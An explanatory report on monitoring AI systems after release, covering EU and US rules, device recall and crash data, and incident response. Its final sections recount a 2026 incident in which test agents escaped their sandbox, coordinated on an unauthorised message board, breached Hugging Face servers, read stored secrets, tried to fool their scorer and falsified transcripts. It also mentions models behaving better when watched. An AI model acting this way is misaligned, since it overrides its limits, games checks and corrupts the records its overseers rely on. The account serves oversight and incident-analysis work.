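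The provider has to write a monitoring plan and include it in the technical file, where a notified body can read it before release. The Act originally required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the plan by February 2026. The European Union's Digital Omnibus replaced this requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so that providers can fit monitoring to their own organisations. Providers of medical devices can add the necessary elements to the monitoring they already do under product law, if this gives equivalent protection. Banks can do something similar with their existing governance for credit scoring.

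It is unclear how much the monitoring duty in Article 72 requires of providers at present. Digital Policy Alert dates the duty from 2 August 2026 for AI in Annex I products, and the Omnibus did not postpone it. But the Omnibus did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the requirements that providers must monitor them against. Until those apply, in December 2027 or August 2028, a provider has little to check its system against.

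Article 72 doesn't specify measures, sample sizes, alarm thresholds or how to retest an update. It also relies on data that deployers "may" provide, so the provider of the hospital tool should secure access to the radiologists' findings in its contract. A reviewer should ask for the plan, the last few monitoring reports, and the full record of one alarm, from the first bad figure to the decision. If there has never been an alarm, she can calculate how likely the thresholds were to produce one.

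### Updates that the FDA approves in advance

American manufacturers generally need a new FDA submission before they make a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets them describe certain changes in advance, so the FDA can review those changes along with the device. Manufacturers can then make the changes without a new submission.

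The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that the changes may be automatic or manual and may differ between hospitals, but must stay within the device's intended use. Changes outside the plan still need a new submission, as do most changes to the plan itself. The provider of the hospital tool could include support for a seventh scanner model in its plan, but extending the tool to children would almost certainly need a new submission.

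The FDA's earlier edition, from December 2024, describes the retesting in detail. For each planned change, the manufacturer should:

1. collect suitable new data and keep the test cases separate from those used for training;
2. retrain the model by the method in the plan;
3. test the whole device against criteria fixed in advance, and compare it with both the original version and the latest one;
4. record any failure to meet the criteria, and not release the change if it cannot resolve the failure;
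5. update the labelling, tell users what has changed, and monitor the new version.

Comparing each update with the original version prevents a slow decline in detection. If the plan instead allowed each update to detect up to one percentage point less than the version before it, five updates could all pass and together take the tool from 94 to 89 per cent.

The manufacturer may repeat a failed test if it finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. This is reasonable if a server crashed halfway through, but it also gives the team an incentive to look for an unrelated cause when a test fails. A reviewer should ask for the results of every test, including those the manufacturer set aside.

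Under the plan, the manufacturer must still produce the evidence it would otherwise have submitted, but it keeps the results in its own files, and the FDA does not check them before the update reaches patients. Another company that wants to show its product is as good as the updated device generally has to compare its product with the version the FDA originally authorised. This keeps unreviewed updates from becoming the standard for the next product.

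Under EU law, a change counts as a "substantial modification" only if the provider did not plan it in the initial conformity assessment and the change affects compliance or alters the system's purpose.

### Can monitoring replace evidence before release?

Some developers want to test systems less before release and rely on strong monitoring to catch the problems that testing missed. The best argument for this is that some evidence can be gathered only once a system is in use. Nobody could drive 275 million miles on a test track to measure a car's death rate, and no simulated shift can show how radiologists will respond to the hospital tool after a year. Delay also harms patients, because those with bleeds stay in the ordinary queue while the provider runs another study. A provider can limit the risk by releasing the tool to one hospital first and expanding only if the results are good.

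Opponents reply that monitoring finds a fault by counting the people it has already affected. They can point to the bank's alarm, which misses a 50 per cent rise in errors in more than half of months. Until one happens, very rare disasters are as hard to count after release as before. Incentives also get worse once customers have paid for a system and built their work around it. Participants in NIST's workshops described a culture of moving fast even where the stakes are high, and saw little incentive for companies to report incidents.

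The two sides are often thinking of different systems. Monitoring can replace some testing if the harm is reversible, someone will detect it quickly, and someone has the power to stop the system. A developer can estimate the potential harm by multiplying the extra errors per month by the number of months until someone stops the system.

If the bank processes 20,000 payslips a month, a rise in errors from 2 to 3 per cent means 200 extra mistakes each month. The alarm will take a little over two months on average, so the bank may have to correct 400 or 500 payslips, which is inconvenient but possible. If the hospital tool's miss rate doubles from 10 to 20 per cent at all 30 hospitals, about 50 more patients a month wait with undetected bleeds, and even an alarm in the first monthly report would come too late for some of them.

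Providers' ability to stop a model varies just as much. A provider that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off in minutes, but once a provider publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy. One workshop participant called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Monitoring may also miss problems if a model behaves better when it detects that it is being watched.

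It therefore seems acceptable to release the payslip reader with less evidence, but not the hospital tool, and least of all a published model with dangerous abilities. The FDA's change plans are a weak precedent for going further, because the manufacturer still has to run the tests.

A provider that cites its monitoring as evidence should also have to test that monitoring before release. It could feed a trial system a batch of scans with known bleeds, lower some of the scores without telling the staff, and time how long it takes someone to switch the tool off.

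## What recalls, injury reports and crash records show

If evidence gathered before release makes AI systems safer, products with more of this evidence should fail less often after release. One provider's monitoring can't test this, because it covers only that provider's products. Public records of recalls, injuries and crashes cover many products, although regulators and volunteers mostly collect them for other purposes.

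### Recalls of medical devices

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked 950 FDA-cleared AI devices against the agency's recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3 per cent), often more than once, for 182 recalls in total. The team used the FDA's public summaries to sort the devices into three groups: those with no reported clinical validation, those tested on existing data and those tested in a trial that collected new data. After adjustment for company type, clearance period and medical specialty, devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

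Of the 182 recalls, 43 per cent came within a year of clearance, about double the figure for all devices that took the same route to market. Part of the difference could be due to the newness of many AI devices, since a device cleared in 2023 has had no time for a late recall. But estimates that allow for this still show that recalls were most frequent in the first year. About 3.4 per cent of devices had their first recall within a year of clearance, another 3.1 per cent in the next two years, and 1.7 per cent in the two years after that.

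*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices followed up to August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8 per cent) by then, according to a dataset that Windecker, one of the team, published with others in 2025.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
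| Yes | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| No | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |

Manufacturers recalled devices without a clinical study three times as often as devices with one. Most of that gap disappeared when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other features of the devices. Where information was missing, the hazard ratio, which compares how quickly recalls occur in two groups, was 1.39. Its 95 per cent interval, 0.84 to 3.52, included 1, which would mean no difference. For a typical device with no safety reports, they estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 3.7 per cent with a clinical study and 4.9 per cent without one, and the intervals for the two estimates overlap almost completely.

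The two studies agree on the direction of the effect but differ on how strong the evidence for it is. They do not independently confirm the effect, because both used the FDA's list of AI devices over much the same period.

Hardware is probably the most important confounder, and Lee and colleagues did not adjust for it. Manufacturers recalled 12.1 per cent of devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1 per cent of software-only devices. If clinical studies made no difference, but 10 per cent of devices with a study and 47 per cent of those without one included hardware, manufacturers would recall 3.1 per cent of the first group and 6.8 per cent of the second. That difference would be most of the gap in the table.

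On the other hand, Ren and colleagues may have adjusted for too much, because their model also included problems that users and manufacturers reported after release. If a poorly tested device confuses its users and the manufacturer recalls it for that reason, adjusting for reports of confusion hides part of the harm done by poor testing. Their statistical method also pulls weak effects towards zero. This is sensible with more than 30 variables and only 43 recalls, but it makes a hazard ratio near 1 weak evidence that clinical studies don't matter.

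Lee and colleagues found that companies listed on the stock market made 53 per cent of the devices but accounted for 92 per cent of the recalls. They suggest that investors may push these companies to launch quickly. Another possible explanation is that large companies sell more units, so more users might find a fault, and employ more people to file recalls. Neither study adjusted for the number of units in use. The figures also leave out faults that manufacturers fix in ordinary software updates without calling them recalls.

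A reviewer can reasonably treat a missing clinical study as a warning sign, but would be wrong to tell the provider of the hospital tool that running a study will cut its recall risk by two thirds.

### Reports of injuries and malfunctions

Recalls are decisions by manufacturers, whereas adverse event reports describe individual cases in which someone suspected that a device had caused or could cause harm. American manufacturers and hospitals must report certain events to the FDA, and anyone else can choose to. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE.

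*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an analysis of 266 MAUDE reports on machine-learning devices from January 2015 to October 2021. The analysis found that 43 reports (16 per cent) described actual harm and another 66 per cent described hazards that could have hurt someone in other circumstances. These are shares of reports, so they do not measure the share of patients who were harmed.

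The reports also provide little information about AI. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports, and most of its problems were mechanical, such as parts that moved unexpectedly or broke. Only 25 reports mainly concerned algorithm errors.

The most useful finding is that reports about how people used the devices described harm more often than reports about faults in the device. The analysts classed 18 reports as problems of use, and ten of those (56 per cent) described harm to a patient, compared with 13 per cent of the reports about faults. In five cases, people who were having a heart attack had used a home heart monitor that showed a normal rhythm. The monitor detects irregular rhythms and cannot detect heart attacks, so the manufacturer called these use errors, but at least one of the five put off seeking help because of the reading. A provider could likewise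 blame a radiologist for trusting the hospital tool when it didn't flag a scan, but that wouldn't help the patient.

Report counts are a poor way to compare products. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* describes a blood glucose monitor with 275 reports, many of which the manufacturer or the user attributed to mistakes such as using an expired test strip. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 reports, including 30 injuries and one death, for only 36 of 691 devices. The other 655 may be safe or rarely used, or nobody may have reported their failures.

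A lack of reports is weak evidence that a device is safe. Ren and colleagues searched MAUDE and the safety notices of 18 European countries, and found nothing about 826 of the 903 devices they studied. Those 826 included 22 of the 43 devices that manufacturers recalled.

### Why a count is not a rate

The number of reports depends on three things multiplied together:

reports = uses × harm per use × share of harm that someone reports

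MAUDE, the FDA's database of medical device reports, records reports of harm but not how often each device is used. Suppose one AI bleed detector has 40 reports and another has ten. If hospitals ran the first on two million scans and the second on 100,000, the first has 20 reports per million scans and the second has 100, five times as many. Even then, the two could be equally harmful if users of the second are five times as likely to report harm.

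The share of problems that people report is usually unknown and probably low. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists reasons why staff don't report problems with medical devices: they fail to connect the harm with the device, don't know how to report it, or work in places where people tend not to report. Staff are especially likely to fail to connect harm with the hospital tool, because a scan it misses stays in the ordinary queue.

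A planned study can supply the total number of cases, which is missing from incident reports. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a review of 1,469 patient visits at 16 Kenyan clinics, which found actively harmful recommendations from a language model in 115 visits, or 7.8 per cent. Of those recommendations, 67 appeared in the final records. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment failed, and no serious harm that seemed to come from the model. Even a carefully measured rate of bad outputs can therefore be very different from the rate of injury.

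### The US crash reporting order

Since 2021, the American road-safety regulator NHTSA has ordered named companies to report crashes that involve driving automation. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving within set limits, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a person supervises. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) keeps the version that took effect in June 2025. A company must report a crash if the system was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before it and the crash meets one of these conditions:

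- Within five days: someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or the crash involved a strike on a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, a towed vehicle also counts.
- By the middle of the following month, for automated driving systems only: the crash damaged property, and the damage probably exceeds $1,000, the automated vehicle hit something, or no other vehicle was involved.

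NHTSA's crash-reporting order does not require companies to report near misses or how many miles their vehicles drive. The agency describes the order as an early warning of defects and says it is not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. NHTSA is planning a rule to make the order permanent.

Companies send NHTSA crash reports that no one has verified, and they have to report only the crashes they hear about. A company whose cars transmit crash data will learn of more crashes than one that relies on owners' complaints. Some companies also used to report driver assistance as automated driving, or the reverse, and NHTSA is still working with them to correct this.

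The June 2025 version no longer requires companies to report many minor crashes. A fall in reports after that date therefore doesn't mean that the cars became safer.

### A driverless fleet compared with human drivers

Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, publishes the mileage that the order leaves out. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta by the end of June 2026.

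| Outcome, per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Crash with an airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Waymo's crash data come from its reports to NHTSA and include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The figures for human drivers come from police records in the same areas, exclude freeways, and are weighted toward the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

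People don't tell the police about every crash, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for an estimated 32 per cent that go unreported. The estimate comes from national data, and the true figure may differ between cities. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's would still be about 74 per cent lower. The other two comparisons are not corrected this way, which probably makes them slightly unfavourable to Waymo.

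Outside researchers have checked the general result. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), used crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. During that period, companies had to report almost any contact, including scrapes too minor for a driver to report to the police. The researchers therefore read the description of each crash and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 per cent of the 736 crashes.

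Of those, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had covered about 50 million miles, according to Carrier Management (2026). That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, Smart Cities Dive reports. Waymo's rate was therefore 68 per cent lower. The judgements were subjective, but they would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result. At the human rate, the same distance would have produced about 203 crashes. If the researchers had wrongly dismissed as many Waymo crashes as they counted, Waymo's rate would still be 37 per cent lower.

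The check was only partly independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage and the companies wrote the descriptions of their own crashes. Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. They judged 50 crashes involving Cruise, a former competitor, serious enough to count, but without Cruise's mileage it is impossible to tell whether that is a high number for the distance its cars drove.

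The results also vary by city. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that Waymo had 76 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and slightly more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figures show 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, whereas the 35 per cent figure covers all police-reportable crashes. The benchmarks also differ. The IIHS study compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the streets its cars use. If those streets are harder to drive safely than average, the IIHS figure understates Waymo's advantage over human drivers, but readers have to trust Waymo's adjustment to know by how much.

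The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the study excluded freeways, where 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen, so its results don't apply there. It also notes that driverless cars often travel empty, which lowers the injury rate because there are fewer people to hurt. Empty trips probably explain only a small part of the difference, since airbag deployments, which also occur in the other vehicle, fell by as much as injuries did.

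Crash counts also leave out harm that happens without a collision. In July 2026, US transport officials urged developers to stop driverless vehicles from interfering with police, fire trucks and ambulances, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. A patient could die because a driverless car blocked an ambulance for five minutes, and the crash rate would not include that death.

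### Outcomes that are still too rare

Chance no longer plausibly explains Waymo's advantage in injuries and airbag deployments. There are fewer serious-injury crashes to compare, but the evidence is still strong. The percentages imply that Waymo had about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo could have been lucky, with a true average of almost nine, but that would still be less than a sixth of the human figure. The count may rise a little because Waymo depends on police reports to classify these crashes and lists a case as unknown until it gets the report.

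The figures for single cities are weaker evidence. Waymo's table shows 100 per cent fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, where it had none in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 over that distance, and a fleet with the same crash rate would have no serious crashes about 15 per cent of the time.

Deaths are still too rare for a reliable comparison with human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes up to the end of 2024, but at the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the expected number is only about half a death over 50 million miles and about three over 271 million. A fleet with half the human death rate would still have three or more deaths over the longer distance about 19 per cent of the time, so one or two deaths more or fewer could change the conclusion. That distance is also just short of the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra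 and Paddock calculated would be needed. Waymo's main table combines deaths with serious injuries, so its 95 per cent reduction is not a figure for deaths alone.

The strong evidence covers only one company's cars, on city streets, with the software they ran at the time. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", which seems about right.

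### 480 public incidents

Outside medicine and transport, most records of AI failures come from the press. The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm from all kinds of AI systems. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) selected 480 incidents from 1,365 of the database's records. They kept those from 2020 to 2026 that they considered relevant to oversight after release, and removed others such as scams and copyright disputes. In 77.1 per cent of the 480 incidents, they found no sign of the monitoring that Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires. Organisations had discovered only 24 of the incidents (5 per cent) through their own monitoring. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or court cases revealed the rest.

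The 77.1 per cent figure is easy to misread because incident reports may not mention monitoring that was in place. The team used software to search the reports for words associated with monitoring, and combined the results with the database's record of how people detected each incident. A journalist writing about a faulty hiring tool, for example, has little reason to mention the employer's monitoring plan, even if the plan was good. The team has not yet compared its automated coding with the judgement of experts.

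The figure also can't be a rate of lawbreaking. The AI Act did not exist when many of these incidents happened, and its requirements for high-risk systems still don't apply. Many of the systems were outside the EU or may not have been high-risk, yet Mumtaz and colleagues applied Article 72 to all 480. They say that their coding does not replace a legal assessment, but they still label the incidents "non-compliant", which misleadingly suggests lawbreaking.

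They also report that 87.5 per cent of the incidents found internally met the monitoring requirement at least partly, compared with 5.3 per cent of the others. This result is partly circular. If how an incident was detected is part of the evidence for whether monitoring existed, incidents detected by monitoring will nearly always meet the requirement.

The share of internal discoveries may also be low because faults that companies catch themselves are less likely to become public. Suppose companies' monitoring catches 900 of 1,000 faults, and 1 per cent of those become public, compared with half of the 100 it misses. The database would then contain nine faults found internally and 50 found by outsiders, so monitoring would seem to catch 15 per cent of faults instead of 90 per cent. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge this bias. Their study is still decent evidence that when an AI failure becomes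 public, the organisation responsible is seldom the one that found it, and that outsiders can rarely check from the public record what monitoring there was.

### What each record leaves out

| Record | What it counts | Who reports | Denominator | What goes unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA recalls | Recalls of devices | Manufacturers | Devices cleared, but not units in use | Faults fixed in ordinary updates |
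| MAUDE | Suspected injuries, deaths and malfunctions | Mostly manufacturers | None | Harm that nobody connects with the device |
| US crash order | Crashes that meet the conditions | Named companies | None | Near misses, and crashes the company never hears of |
| Waymo's comparison | Crashes on driverless miles | Waymo, and the police for human drivers | Miles driven | Freeway driving, and harm without a collision |
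| AI Incident Database | Failures that became public | Journalists, users, researchers and others | None | Failures that organisations keep quiet |

Of the five, only Waymo's comparison has a denominator that measures use, so it is the only one that can support a claim about how often a system fails. The comparison is possible because the company chose to publish its mileage. Teoh and colleagues want national reporting of miles, partly because reading every crash description by hand will become impossible as fleets grow. The equivalent for the hospital tool would be the number of scans it processes each month, which the provider could publish without revealing anything about patients.

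A rise in reports is hard to interpret without a denominator. Suppose the hospital tool misses 20 bleeds in a year and staff report two of them. The hospital then adds a button that sends a report in ten seconds, and the provider improves the tool. The next year, the tool misses ten bleeds and staff report eight, so reports have quadrupled even though misses have halved. New legal duties to report AI incidents could similarly raise the number of reports nationally even as incidents fall.

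When reports increase, a reviewer can look for signs of whether the product is getting worse or reporting is improving. Better reporting mostly adds minor events and near misses, because people already tend to report deaths. If serious events rise as fast as minor ones while use stays constant, the product is probably getting worse. An audit of samples is a better check, because its result doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report.

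Buyers who simply prefer the product with the fewest reports reward providers that make reporting difficult.

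## Incident response: preparation, reporting and investigation

An AI failure does more harm the longer people take to notice and stop it. Suppose the provider of the hospital tool sends an update to 30 hospitals, and the new version flags no bleeds. Together, the hospitals see about 6,000 bleeds a year. If staff notice within an hour and restore the old version half an hour later, about one patient with a bleed loses a place at the front of the queue. If they take a week to do both, about 115 patients do.

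A reviewer needs evidence of how the provider would respond to a failure and how it has investigated past failures.

### Evidence of readiness

| Element | What the plan might state | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-makers | The head of radiology or a named deputy may switch the tool off | An unannounced call at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, and the time until someone with authority answers |
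| Severity levels | Two missed bleeds on one shift count as severe | Several staff grade the same ten invented cases separately, and their grades mostly agree |
| Shutdown | One command turns the tool off everywhere | A timed shutdown after which every queue returns to order of arrival |
| Rollback | The provider can restore the previous version | A trial restoration with matching hashes and scores |
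| Protected logs | The tool cannot change its own records | A failed attempt to alter an entry using the tool's own permissions |
| Contacts | A list of hospitals, suppliers and authorities | Dated test messages and the replies |
| Exercises | Staff practise twice a year | Times to detect, contain and recover, and a list of what went wrong |

Severity levels are useful only if the people on duty can apply them with the facts they have. "Two missed bleeds on one shift" is a better trigger for switching off the hospital tool than "a patient came to harm", because the radiologist will know when two bleeds have been missed, while nobody may know for days whether a delay did any damage.

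An incident response exercise should measure how long detection, containment and recovery take. Suppose the provider secretly lowers the scores on a trial system at 02:00. The radiologist notices at 03:10, the deputy switches the tool off at 03:40, and waiting times return to normal at 09:00. Detection took 70 minutes, containment 30 minutes and recovery over five hours. If the target was to switch the tool off within an hour of the fault, the response missed it, even if everyone followed the plan. Training the deputy to act faster would save at most 30 minutes, and detection alone took more than an hour, so the provider should work on detection.

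Passing a few exercises is weak evidence that staff are prepared for an incident. Staff with a 63 per cent chance of failing each exercise would still pass three in a row about 5 per cent of the time.

A written plan alone shows even less. It can't show that the deputy's phone number still works, that she knows she may act without asking the provider, or that she would switch off a popular product in the middle of the night on limited evidence.

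### Who must report, and how soon

Several laws require developers to tell the authorities about serious incidents, but they differ in what counts and how quickly the report is due.

| Rule | Trigger | First report due | Recipient | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk system leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | At most 15 days after the provider learns of it; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | The market surveillance authority where it happened | The first report may be incomplete |
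| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Relevant information and possible corrective measures |
| EU code of practice | The same kinds of harm, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Dates, harm, chain of events, the model's role, the response and the causes |
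| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour case | The date, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use |
| New York, RAISE Act | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Little more than the date and a brief summary |

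Arnold and Llerena (2026) write in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that Illinois's SB 315 defines a critical safety incident in the same words as the California and New York laws. They add that the state laws call for little more than a date and a brief summary. The EU code calls for much more, including a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

For medical devices like the hospital tool, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental-rights law. If the tool misses a bleed and the patient dies, the provider reports the death under medical device law instead. Under both laws, the deadline runs from when the provider learns of the incident, so poor monitoring delays it.

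Article 73 also bars a provider from altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes until it has told the authorities. This can conflict with the need to repair a dangerous system quickly, so the plan should include saving a complete copy of the system before anyone changes it.

The Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template for Article 73 in September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (European Commission, 2025) gives August 2026 as the start date, but the Digital Omnibus has since postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. Providers should check whether the Commission has adopted a final text before building their procedures around the draft.

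### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had caused a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. During an internal cybersecurity test, AI agents had escaped an isolated test environment, exchanged information on an unauthorised message board, and used exposed credentials and software flaws to enter parts of Hugging Face's systems. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI never released, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, with some safeguards switched off for the test.

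About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reports that the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes three earlier occasions when its staff saw part of the problem:

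- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. They took it offline, rebuilt it and revoked the agents' credentials.

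Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet early the next day. The leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or see why it mattered, although another team had noticed it in May. OpenAI had monitoring, on-call staff and most of the relevant facts before the attack, but nobody put the facts together and stopped the test.

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the breach on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. It had also told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, another alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents.

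| Interval | Time taken |
|---|---|
| First warning in late May to the alert of 19 July | Nearly 8 weeks |
| First known leak of Hugging Face's server credentials to that alert | 8 days 7 hours |
| Alert to the first steps to stop the tests | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Alert to telling Hugging Face | About a day |
| Alert to shutting down the last known running version of the research model's family | 10 days |

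During those five and a half hours, the agents, which had also begun attacking OpenAI's own systems, read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI acted much faster once it understood what had happened, telling Hugging Face on 20 July and the public a day later.

### How the account changed

OpenAI corrected its first account several times. On 21 July, it described the research model as "pre-release", but a week later it said it had never planned to release the model. The same update disclosed that agents had used accounts on four other services during the incident.

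The explanation of the agents' motive changed too. OpenAI first wrote that all the evidence suggested the agents were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test. METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, since many already believed their tasks were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the scorer lacked the check the agents were trying to get around, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

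Such corrections are normal while an investigation is under way. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) argues that it would be wrong to change the claims silently, because a dated correction preserves a record of what each organisation knew and when. A reviewer should ask for every version of an incident report. If a provider can produce only the latest one, nobody can check what it told affected customers in the first week.

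### OpenAI's explanation and its critics

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and attributes it to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and agents that influenced one another. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI also argues that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

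The part of the explanation about impossible tasks is convincing, but the word "rare" is harder to accept. OpenAI's review found that serious forms of unauthorised communication had increased during one of the training runs behind the research model. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May.

Critics focused first on disclosure. Three days after the announcement, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said that the company should share "far more details" (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). The August report supplied many of those details and gave critics grounds for a stronger complaint. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) summarised the report as showing that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI partly agrees.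 It wrote in the technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in a blog post published the same day that they "should have".

OpenAI promised to isolate its test environments better, monitor models' written reasoning more widely, and train models to stop safely when a task is impossible. It also promised clearer rules on when to escalate, who must respond, and who may stop or restart a test. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false.

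The 30-minute rule is the best of these promises because it tells staff in advance what to do when they are unsure. On 27 June, the on-call staff knew that something odd was happening and let it continue. Under the new rule, the test should stop unless they can show that the alert is a false positive. Staff could still disagree about an alert for behaviour that is real but seems harmless, so the severity levels must always class leaving the test environment as severe.

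OpenAI also states that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the company improved its monitors' ability to find this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. Replaying the incident therefore tests them on a case they were tuned to catch. The claim also assumes that the people paged would have stopped the test, which those who received the June alert did not do.

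### Records that proved false

The agents believed that the scorer would read a transcript of their actions, so they looked for ways to falsify it. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7 per cent, METR found clear evidence that an agent had made the record differ from what it did. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that prints "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST".

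All the cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI's technical report states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, because the altered transcripts were the ones OpenAI gave METR as evidence. Perhaps the graders and monitors use a different record. If so, OpenAI should identify it and let someone compare it with the transcripts.

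The message board could also have changed before anyone saved it. OpenAI copied its contents on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the service that stored it. METR thinks important changes are unlikely, but it had no transcripts from that day to check.

Logs therefore need protection from the system they describe. The hospital tool should send each entry to a separate server that accepts new entries but doesn't let the tool edit or delete old ones. The provider can also chain the entries by including in each one a hash of the entry before it, so that changing an old entry breaks the chain. An intruder who controls the whole log can recompute the hashes, so someone outside the company, such as the hospital, should keep a copy of the latest hash each day.

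Preserving a log doesn't help if an entry was false when the system wrote it. For example, the log may record that the tool scored a scan at 02:10 when it skipped the scan. The only defence is a second record from a part of the system that the tool doesn't control. The scanner records when it sent the image, and the reporting software records when the radiologist opened it. Investigators can compare these records with the tool's log and focus on any point where they disagree.

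METR similarly picked 100 messages from the board at random and tried to find the action behind each one in the transcripts. It concluded from this that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's relevant activity. A provider can run the same kind of check every month, before it has an incident to investigate.

### Six days on site

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the period they examined, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with them on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why.

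That scope left out the warning in May, the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, how well the safeguards worked, and the company's response and planned fixes. The outside report is therefore good evidence about the agents, but it provides almost no evidence about whether OpenAI should have stopped the tests earlier, for which readers have only OpenAI's account.

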